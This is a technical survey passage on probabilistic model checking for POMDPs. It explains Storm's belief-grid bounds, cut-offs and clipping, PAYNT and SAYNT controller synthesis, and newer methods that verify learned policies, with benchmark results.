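Refinement raises the resolution first for the observations with the worst approximations. Storm gives each off-grid belief a score of $(nw-1)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of states the agent considers possible and $w$ is the largest weight of any neighbour. The score is 1 if the belief is a grid point, and close to 0 if it is far from all its neighbours. The belief $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ above scores 1/3. Refining only some observations saves memory, but the scores are a rule of thumb, so Storm may refine the wrong ones.

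The program decides whether to cut off exploration at a belief based on how much that belief could still affect the result. It explores further only if the upper and lower bounds at the belief differ noticeably, a nearly optimal policy from the previous round can reach the belief, and the number of beliefs already explored is below a limit. The threshold for the relative gap between the bounds starts at 0.1 and shrinks to a quarter of its previous value in each later round. Stricter conditions keep the model small but leave pessimistic estimates at its edge.

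Finally, the program must choose which old transitions to rewire. A transition built on the coarse grid still leads to distant grid points after the grid is refined. Rewiring recomputes its destinations, which tightens the bound but repeats work and may introduce new beliefs to explore. Storm rewires an action only if a nearly optimal policy uses it and the grid has changed for at least one of its successors. Bork and colleagues tried six settings for these rules and usually got similar results, although the bound for one refuelling model ranged from 0.48 to 0.61.

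### The nine-state example

In the nine-state example from the first section, some policy reaches the bad state with probability 0.65, but none reaches it with probability 0.7. An agent that sees the current state can reach the bad state with certainty, so the fully observable analysis gives an upper bound of 1.

Bork and colleagues use a grid with 11 beliefs. Nine put probability 1 on a single state, one is split equally between $s_3$ and $s_4$, and one puts 1/4 on $s_5$ and 3/4 on $s_6$. Action $a$ takes the agent out of $s_0$ with probability 4/5 and leaves it with the belief computed in the first section, 3/4 on $s_1$ and 1/4 on $s_2$. This belief isn't on the grid, so the finite MDP moves to the belief with probability 1 on $s_1$ with probability $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac35$, and to the one with probability 1 on $s_2$ with probability 1/5. The agent in the finite MDP therefore learns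 which of the two states it is in, which the real agent would not know.

At other beliefs, the agent gets less information from the grid. One such belief gives $s_0$, $s_5$ and $s_6$ probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The weights are 1/2 for $s_0$, 1/18 for $s_5$ and 4/9 for the mixed belief, so the agent never becomes certain that it is in $s_6$, although knowing this would have helped it.

The best policy in this finite MDP reaches the bad state with probability 3/4. This proves that the POMDP satisfies a risk limit of 0.75, but not whether it satisfies a limit of 0.7. The gap comes from the approximation, so the next step is to refine the approximation. Bork and colleagues illustrate this on a slightly different grid with two cut-offs. They add one grid belief, explore beyond one of the cut-offs and rewire a single action, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

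### What the 2020 experiments found

Bork and colleagues compared Storm with the implementation by Norman and colleagues in PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. That implementation uses the same kind of grid, with one resolution throughout, and also builds a policy to obtain the opposite bound. Each run had a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory, and the refinement loop ran for at most 30 minutes.

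| Model | States | Full visibility | PRISM, resolution 4 | Storm, refinement loop | Best value known from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypt 4, maximum probability | 1,972 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.79 | exactly 0.33 | exactly 0.33 |
| Crypt 6, maximum probability | about 70,000 | 1 | out of memory | at most 0.94 | exactly 0.2 |
| Refuel 8, maximum probability | 470 | 0.99 | out of memory | at most 0.58 | at least 0.45 |
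| Rocks 12, minimum cost | 6,553 | 16.5 | timed out | exactly 20 | at most 35.4 |
| Grid 4 with uncertain movement, minimum cost | 17 | 3.56 | 4.06 to 4.7 | at least 4.61 | at most 4.7 |

On Crypt 4 at resolution 4, PRISM and Storm both proved a bound of only 0.79. PRISM took 20 seconds and used about 50,000 grid points, while Storm took under a second and used about 5,000. At resolution 12, PRISM ran out of memory, and Storm proved the exact bound of 0.33 in 1.4 seconds. Storm is probably faster because it builds the model during exploration and is better engineered. Cut-offs made no noticeable difference when the resolution was fixed.

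They were essential on Rocks 12, in which an agent has to collect certain rocks but must use an unreliable sensor to find out which ones. Sensing and collecting both have a cost. The loop found a finite model that covered everything the best policy could encounter, so the minimum cost is exactly 20. On the much smaller Grid 4, the loop ran out of memory before the bounds met, so the number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a POMDP is to verify.

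The method failed on Crypt 6. After 30 minutes, the refinement loop had built a model with about 7 million beliefs and proved only that the probability was at most 0.94. The exact belief MDP, which this model was meant to simplify, has only about 20,000 beliefs. Storm explored all of them in 8.5 seconds and found that the probability is exactly 0.2.

The grid can cause this growth because each off-grid belief leads to several neighbours, many of which the real agent would never hold. The results for the two Crypt models may differ because their values are 1/3 and 1/5. If their beliefs involve similar fractions, resolution 12 can represent the thirds exactly, but repeatedly doubling 3 never gives a resolution that can represent fifths. Bork and colleagues also tested a version that picks, for each belief, the largest allowed resolution with the fewest neighbours. It found the exact value for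 Crypt 6.

It therefore makes sense to check first whether the reachable belief MDP is finite. It always is if the POMDP has no cycles, and a simple analysis of the model's cycles can identify some other cases. If it is finite, exploring it directly is worth trying before any grid, although this can be slower. For one network model, exact exploration took 612 seconds and about 30 million beliefs, while a grid of resolution 12 gave the same value of 557 in about four seconds. If the loop stalls, a hand-picked resolution may help. For a version of Grid 4 with more uncertain movement, resolution 12 proved that the cost is at least 6.18, compared with 5.92 from the loop.

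The bottleneck in these runs was storing and looking up beliefs and computing their neighbours, which took longer than model checking the finite MDP. A faster MDP solver would have helped little, so the better target is the number of beliefs, and avoiding unnecessary ones could help a great deal.

In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) argue that breadth-first exploration covers too much of the belief space. Their algorithm follows one path at a time, using the current upper and lower bounds to choose where to go next. Similar searches work well with discounting, but without it they can get stuck in loops. If an action leads from a belief back to itself, updating that belief's upper bound from its successor can leave it at 1 indefinitely. The algorithm therefore resets its upper bounds periodically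 and recomputes them over everything explored so far. Ho and colleagues report tighter bounds and shorter running times than existing methods on almost all their benchmarks. They prove convergence only for the lower bound, and only under certain conditions.

### Running the analysis in Storm

Storm's 2026 tutorial, by Volk and colleagues, shows how to run a belief analysis from Python. The user builds the POMDP, either in Python or in PRISM's modelling language, and specifies what the agent observes. The rest takes a few lines, here with a generic label for the bad states:

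```
props = stormpy.parse_properties('Pmax=? [F "bad"]')
checker = BeliefExplorationModelCheckerDouble(pomdp, options)
result = checker.check(props[0].raw_formula, [])
print(result.lower_bound, result.upper_bound)
```

`Pmax=?` is the query for the maximum probability, and `F "bad"` means eventually reaching a state labeled "bad". The options control the exploration. The result is an interval, and its upper end is the bound that holds for every policy.

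The fruit-picking game from the first section has 22,469 states and 546 observations when the players cannot see the trees. Both ends of the interval are 0.63135, so the answer is exact to five decimal places. Setting `force_fully_observable=True` in Storm's ordinary model-checking call gives the value for players who see everything. This value is worth computing first because the belief analysis can take much longer, as it did in the version of the game with stolen fruit.

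### Classes of POMDPs with a guarantee

Norman and colleagues cite a proof that grid bounds converge as the resolution increases if expected rewards are finite, but nobody can calculate in advance what resolution a given accuracy requires. The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues is guaranteed to reach any chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ on the models they call posterior-deterministic, described in the first section, in which the current state, action and next observation determine the next state.

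An agent in such a model may be unsure where it started, but the number of states it considers possible never increases, so once it knows its state, it never loses track of it. A standard example is the Tiger problem, in which an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can listen as often as it likes before opening one, but it may mishear. The tiger doesn't move, so every observation gives the agent evidence about where the tiger is.

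The algorithm explores the belief MDP as a tree and uses three shortcuts to prevent endless branches:

- If the agent can keep collecting observations until it is almost certain which group of states it is in, the algorithm splits the belief into those groups and solves each separately. In the Tiger problem, the agent wins with probability 1 once it knows where the tiger is, so its value from the start is also 1.
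- If staying in part of the model teaches the agent nothing more, only finitely many beliefs can occur there. The algorithm lists them and picks the best way out.
- If a state's probability falls below $\varepsilon/(2|Q|)$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states, the algorithm drops it. It can do this at most $|Q|-1$ times on any branch, so the total error from dropping states stays below $\varepsilon/2$.

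Splitting a belief reveals information, just as jumping to a grid neighbour does, but a real agent could get this information by waiting, so the split doesn't change the value. The known bound on the running time is triply exponential in the size of the model, and Fijalkow and colleagues don't know whether a much faster algorithm exists. Their theorem shows what is computable but is not a practical replacement for Storm.

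Grids can also come with a guarantee if the agent is certain to learn its exact state sooner or later. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies the probability of reaching target beliefs in such models. The proof divides a run into blocks of $n$ steps. If each block has a probability of at least $q$ of settling the outcome, the outcome is still open after $k$ blocks with probability at most $(1-q)^k$. With $q=0.1$, this bound falls below 1% after 44 blocks. The algorithm can therefore ignore everything after a known number of steps and approximate the earlier steps with a grid over the beliefs. The computation takes exponential time in the worst case.

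## Finding better controllers by exploring beliefs and searching

An upper bound can show that no controller is good enough, but a designer who wants to build a good controller needs a lower bound. The grid method cannot provide one because its weighted averages are never below the true value. In 2022, Bork and colleagues published two methods whose estimates are never too high: cut-offs based on a known policy, and belief clipping.

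### Cut-offs based on a known policy

The program first picks a policy $\sigma$ that the agent could really follow, and computes its expected reward $U^\sigma(s)$ from every state. When it stops exploring at a belief $b$, it uses the estimate

$$U^\sigma(b)=\sum_s b(s)\cdot U^\sigma(s).$$

The agent can earn this amount by switching to $\sigma$ at that point, so the best policy earns at least as much. The cut-offs for upper bounds use the same kind of sum, but with values for an agent that sees the state.

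In the two-state example, playing $a$ twice leads to a belief of 1/4 on $s_0$ and 3/4 on $s_1$. The memoryless controller with $p=0.9$ achieves a value of about 0.82 from $s_0$ and 1 from $s_1$, where waiting does no harm. The cut-off value is $\tfrac14\cdot0.82+\tfrac34\cdot1$, or about 0.95. An agent that plays $a$ twice and then follows this controller is guaranteed about 0.95, compared with 0.82 if it follows the controller from the start. Each further step of exploration halves the gap to 1.

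### Belief clipping

These cut-offs work poorly if the known policy is bad, and like those for upper bounds, they cope badly with beliefs that converge slowly. Clipping replaces a belief with a nearby one that the program does explore. It removes some probability $\mu(s)\le b(s)$ from each state and rescales the rest:

$$(b\ominus\mu)(s)=\frac{b(s)-\mu(s)}{1-\sum_{s'}\mu(s')}.$$

Let $\tilde b$ be the new belief, $\Delta$ the smallest total probability that has to go, and $\delta(s)$ the part of it that comes from state $s$. Then

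$$V(b)\;\ge\;(1-\Delta)\cdot V(\tilde b)+\sum_s\delta(s)\cdot L(s),$$

where $L(s)$ is the lowest expected reward that any policy could get from $s$, even one that sees the state. To see why, think of $b$ as a lottery that draws the state from $\tilde b$ with probability $1-\Delta$ and from the removed part otherwise. An agent that plays the best policy for $\tilde b$ earns $V(\tilde b)$ in the first case and at least $L(s)$ in the second, and it never needs to know which case it is in.

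Clipping the belief $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ to certainty of $s_1$ removes probability $\tfrac14$ from $s_0$. The lowest reward from $s_0$ is 0, so the guarantee is $\tfrac34\cdot1=\tfrac34$. The cut-off gave 0.95 because it included the reward the agent could collect from $s_0$.

Bork and colleagues choose which belief to clip to using mixed-integer linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each candidate belief gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. Other variables hold the amounts $\delta(s)$, and the solver minimises their sum, $\Delta$. If the minimum is 1, no candidate is suitable. The program solves one such problem at every belief where it stops exploring, then adds both the cut-off and the clip to the finite MDP as actions, so the model checker can pick the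 better one.

Cut-offs alone took less than a second to prove a lower bound of 0.45 for the refuelling model Refuel 08, where the grid gave an upper bound of 0.51. For Drone 4-1, which has 1,226 states, the lower bound was 0.79 and the upper bound was 0.94. Clipping with candidates from a grid of resolution 2 improved neither lower bound, and at resolution 3 both runs timed out after two hours. On a network model with about 200,000 states, clipping increased the running time from 290 to 6,640 seconds without changing the bound of 769.

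The main exception was Rocks 12, where the aim is to minimise a cost, so a controller gives an upper bound. Cut-offs gave a cost of 38 in about a second, while clipping found the optimal cost of 20 in 230 seconds. Bork and colleagues conclude that clipping generally does not improve on cut-offs. Improving the policy used at the cut-offs is usually a better use of time, and one way to do this is to search for controllers directly.

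### How PAYNT searches for controllers

Andriushchenko, Češka, Katoen and a colleague describe such a search in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) and built it into the tool PAYNT. PAYNT searches only deterministic controllers. There are finitely many of these for any given number of memory nodes, but the number grows fast as nodes are added. With four actions and six observations, there are 4,096 controllers with one node and about 69 billion with two.

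To avoid testing them one by one, PAYNT analyses whole families:

1. Combine the family into one MDP, in which a policy may choose differently in every pair of state and memory node, even if the states look alike.
2. Compute the best value in this MDP. If it misses the target, discard the whole family.
3. If the best policy makes the same choice in all states that look alike, it is a real controller, so keep it and raise the target to its value.
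4. Otherwise, find the observation and node where the conflicting choices matter most, split the family according to these choices, and repeat for each part.

PAYNT can also test individual controllers. When one fails, a few of its choices are often enough to cause the failure. For example, if three choices trap the agent in a corner of a maze, the controller's other choices make no difference, so PAYNT can discard every controller that shares those three.

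The search starts with memoryless controllers and adds memory only for observations that need it. In a maze with 11 states, the agent has to go right in one cell and left in another that looks the same, so no memoryless controller is certain to reach the goal. PAYNT adds a memory node for that observation and still finds no solution. It then adds a memory node for a second ambiguous observation and finds a controller that needs about 7.17 steps on average, which more memory cannot improve.

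Extra nodes also create duplicate controllers, because swapping two nodes gives a controller that behaves identically. PAYNT removes duplicates by barring certain actions in certain nodes. This speeds up the search, but after nodes have been added several times, it can remove the best controller.

PAYNT did well on models with few observations and actions. In a hallway navigation task, it found a controller that needed 14.9 steps, while Storm's best needed 19.2. For Drone 4-2, it found a small controller in about ten minutes, whose success probability of 0.97 matches the known upper bound. It did badly on Rocks 12, which has 1,645 observations, and its best controller there had a cost of 42.

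### Combining the two methods

Belief exploration and controller search fail on different models. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023), which Katoen also co-wrote, illustrates this with two small POMDPs. In the first, the best policy always plays the same action and needs four steps. PAYNT finds it in under a second, but the belief MDP is infinite, and after Storm explores 1,000 beliefs, its controller still needs about 4.1 steps. The second has only nine beliefs, so Storm solves it easily, while PAYNT has to search among about 20 billion candidate controllers.

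Their tool SAYNT alternates between the two methods, by default with 60 seconds of search and 10 seconds of exploration:

1. PAYNT searches for a controller and passes the best one to Storm.
2. Storm explores beliefs and uses this controller for its cut-offs. At each cut-off, it picks the memory node from which the controller does best.
3. SAYNT turns Storm's policy into a finite-state controller with one node per explored belief. When a run leaves the explored beliefs, PAYNT's controller takes over.
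4. PAYNT notes which actions this policy uses for each observation and searches controllers with only those actions first. The number of different actions also suggests how much memory each observation needs.

With Storm's policy, PAYNT needed a tenth as many model-checking runs on the nine-belief example. The restriction in step 4 may exclude the best controller, so PAYNT searches the excluded controllers afterwards.

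The effect is clearest on Lanes+, an artificial model that Andriushchenko and colleagues built to be hard for both methods. The aim is to minimise the expected number of steps, and each tool had 15 minutes. Storm alone found a controller that needs 18,870 steps, and PAYNT alone found one with two memory nodes that needs 8,223. Storm then used PAYNT's controller for its cut-offs and reached 6,471. The full loop reached 4,805, and the grid method proves that no policy needs fewer steps.

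| Model | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Bound for every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+, minimum steps | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | at least 4,805 |
| Drone 8-2, maximum probability | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 | at most 0.99 |
| Refuel 20, maximum probability | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | at most 0.99 |
| Hallway, minimum steps | 15.54 | 12.55 | 12.55 | at least 11.5 |

SAYNT improved on the better of the two tools by up to about 40%, although on some models it gained nothing. It also used a third to a quarter of the memory of Storm, which on its own soon filled 64 GB. On Rocks 12 SAYNT was slower, taking 235 seconds to find the controller that Storm found in 15 seconds with clipping turned on.

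The user gets two controllers, one from PAYNT and one based on beliefs, and the PAYNT controller is typically ten to a hundred times smaller. On a model called Query, the PAYNT controller earned a reward of 509.49 with a table of 26 entries, while the belief-based controller earned 511.32 with about 7,700 entries. On Lanes+, the PAYNT controller needed 6,591 steps, which was much worse than the belief-based controller.

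On Refuel 20, the best controller found succeeds with probability 0.24 and the upper bound is 0.99, which are too far apart to show whether the controller is nearly optimal or very poor. If the value stops improving from round to round, the loop may have found the optimum or may be stuck, and only a tighter upper bound can show which.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison with SARSOP, a planner typically used for discounted rewards. SARSOP concentrates on beliefs that good policies are likely to reach. With common discount factors, it beat SAYNT on most benchmarks. They did not find this surprising, because SAYNT's underlying model checker does not support discounting and solves a much harder problem. When the discount factor was very close to 1 and the agent could reach many beliefs, SARSOP typically failed to improve on its initial estimates, and SAYNT did better.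 SARSOP's policies also require the agent to keep computing its belief while it runs, whereas a finite-state controller only has to look up its next move.

### Learning a policy, then verifying it

Three papers from 2026 start from policies or planners that come without guarantees. Katoen is not an author of any of them, but two rely on tools he helped develop.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network with memory on simulated runs of the POMDP. Nobody can compute the exact value of such a policy in general, so their method, Lexpop, extracts a small finite-state controller that imitates it. Lexpop does this either by merging histories after which the network behaves similarly or by training a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. Storm then checks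 the resulting Markov chain, so the controller's value is exact even if it imitates the network imperfectly.

Lexpop and SAYNT each had about 30 minutes per model. The Lexpop figures below are for controllers from the second extraction method, averaged over ten runs (leaving out the most extreme ones).

| Model | States | SAYNT | Neural policy, estimated | Lexpop controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
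| Rocks 16, reward | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network 5-10-8, reward | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Evade, probability | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone 2-8-1, probability | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Lexpop performed best on five of the seven models, with controllers of only three nodes. On the largest models, SAYNT barely improved on its initial memoryless policy. SAYNT did better on Rocks 16, where full knowledge of the model helps.

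In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) build a controller from the recommendations of DESPOT, a planner that picks one action at a time by sampling possible futures. The controller must avoid bad states forever with probability above a threshold. They prove that if any policy achieves this, some finite-state controller does too. Almost every run that stays safe eventually reaches a belief from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. A controller can therefore remember the history for a fixed number of steps, until enough runs have reached such a belief, and then switch to a finite-memory policy that keeps those runs safe.

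Their algorithm, CPLUS, collects DESPOT's recommendations for some histories and generalises them into a controller, which Storm checks. If the controller fails, Storm returns a set of bad runs. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, then corrects the controller and repeats the check.

In one example, a robot has to stay safe with probability above 0.7 on a grid four cells wide. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and leaving the grid counts as failure. The first controller always moves right, so the robot leaves the grid within four moves with probability $0.9^4$, about 0.66. DESPOT recommends going up after the third move. The corrected four-node controller moves right three times and then up and down between safe cells, which keeps the robot safe with probability $0.9^3=0.729$.

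DESPOT works with a discount factor of 0.95, but Storm checks the undiscounted requirement. A poor recommendation from DESPOT can therefore make CPLUS fail, but it cannot make CPLUS return an unsafe controller. CPLUS is certain to finish if DESPOT's recommendations form a good enough finite-state policy.

Neither CPLUS nor PAYNT did better on every task. In a hallway where the robot has to move right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none within ten minutes. On random grids with holes to avoid, PAYNT solved 39 of 40 tasks almost instantly with one-node controllers, and CPLUS solved 28. Storm's belief exploration proved only the trivial lower bound of 0 on these grids, even after exploring millions of beliefs, because the policies at its cut-offs did not keep the robot safe forever. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using several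 tools side by side.

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, consider goals in linear temporal logic, which can require for example that a robot keep returning to a charging station forever. Their link to Katoen's work is looser. They use a standard construction from his textbook with Baier to combine the POMDP with an automaton that tracks the goal.

For such goals, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy has any chance of success. An algorithm can decide whether a policy can succeed with probability 1, because that depends only on the set of states the agent considers possible, and there are finitely many such sets. Zhou and colleagues find the sets from which success is certain and reward the agent for the probability its belief places on one of them. If this probability is 0.7, the agent can follow the policy for that set and succeed with probability at least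 0.7. As in belief clipping, this bound counts the remaining 0.3 as failure.

Rewarding individual states instead would be too optimistic. In one of their examples, the agent could succeed from either of two states that look alike, but each needs a different action. The action that works in one leads to a dead end from the other. A sampling planner uses the new rewards to look for actions that increase the certified probability of success. When the agent reaches a belief from which success is certain, it can switch to the verified policy.

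### When the probabilities are uncertain

All the guarantees so far assume that the model's transition probabilities are correct, and verifying a controller on that model does not show how it would perform if they were wrong. In the two-state example, two controllers earn about 0.98. One plays $a$ six times and then $b$, and the other is memoryless and plays $a$ with probability 0.99. If $a$ really moves the agent to $s_1$ with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the counting controller earns $1-0.7^6$, or about 0.88, while the memoryless one earns about 0.97.

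A hidden-model POMDP represents this kind of uncertainty as a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities or rewards. The agent doesn't know which one it is in. A controller's robust value is its value in the POMDP on the list where it performs worst. If the list contains the two versions above, the counting controller's robust value is 0.88. Related work on robust POMDPs allows infinitely many models.

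Hudák and colleagues extend Lexpop to hidden-model POMDPs. They train a neural policy on a few of the POMDPs and extract a controller, then use PAYNT to find the POMDP on the list where this controller does worst. They add that POMDP to the training set and repeat. The resulting guarantee covers the whole list because PAYNT analyzes every POMDP on it.

They compared Lexpop with rfPG, an earlier method that improves a controller by following the gradient on its current worst case. On a drone model with 3,200 variants and up to 44,000 states, rfPG reached a robust success probability of 0.01 and Lexpop reached 0.59. The gradient required so much computation on this model that they had to limit rfPG to one memory node. rfPG did better on the two smallest of the seven models.

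Choosing the worst POMDP in each round proved essential. When Hudák and colleagues picked training POMDPs for the drone model at random, training became unstable, and the extracted controllers did far worse on the full list than the neural policy had on its training POMDPs. Even with the worst-case choice, the extracted controllers still did worse than the neural policy on some models. On one where the agent has to avoid obstacles, the gap grew as the neural policy improved. A version of the extraction network without the memory limit matched the neural policy, so the loss came from restricting the controller to a few memory nodes.
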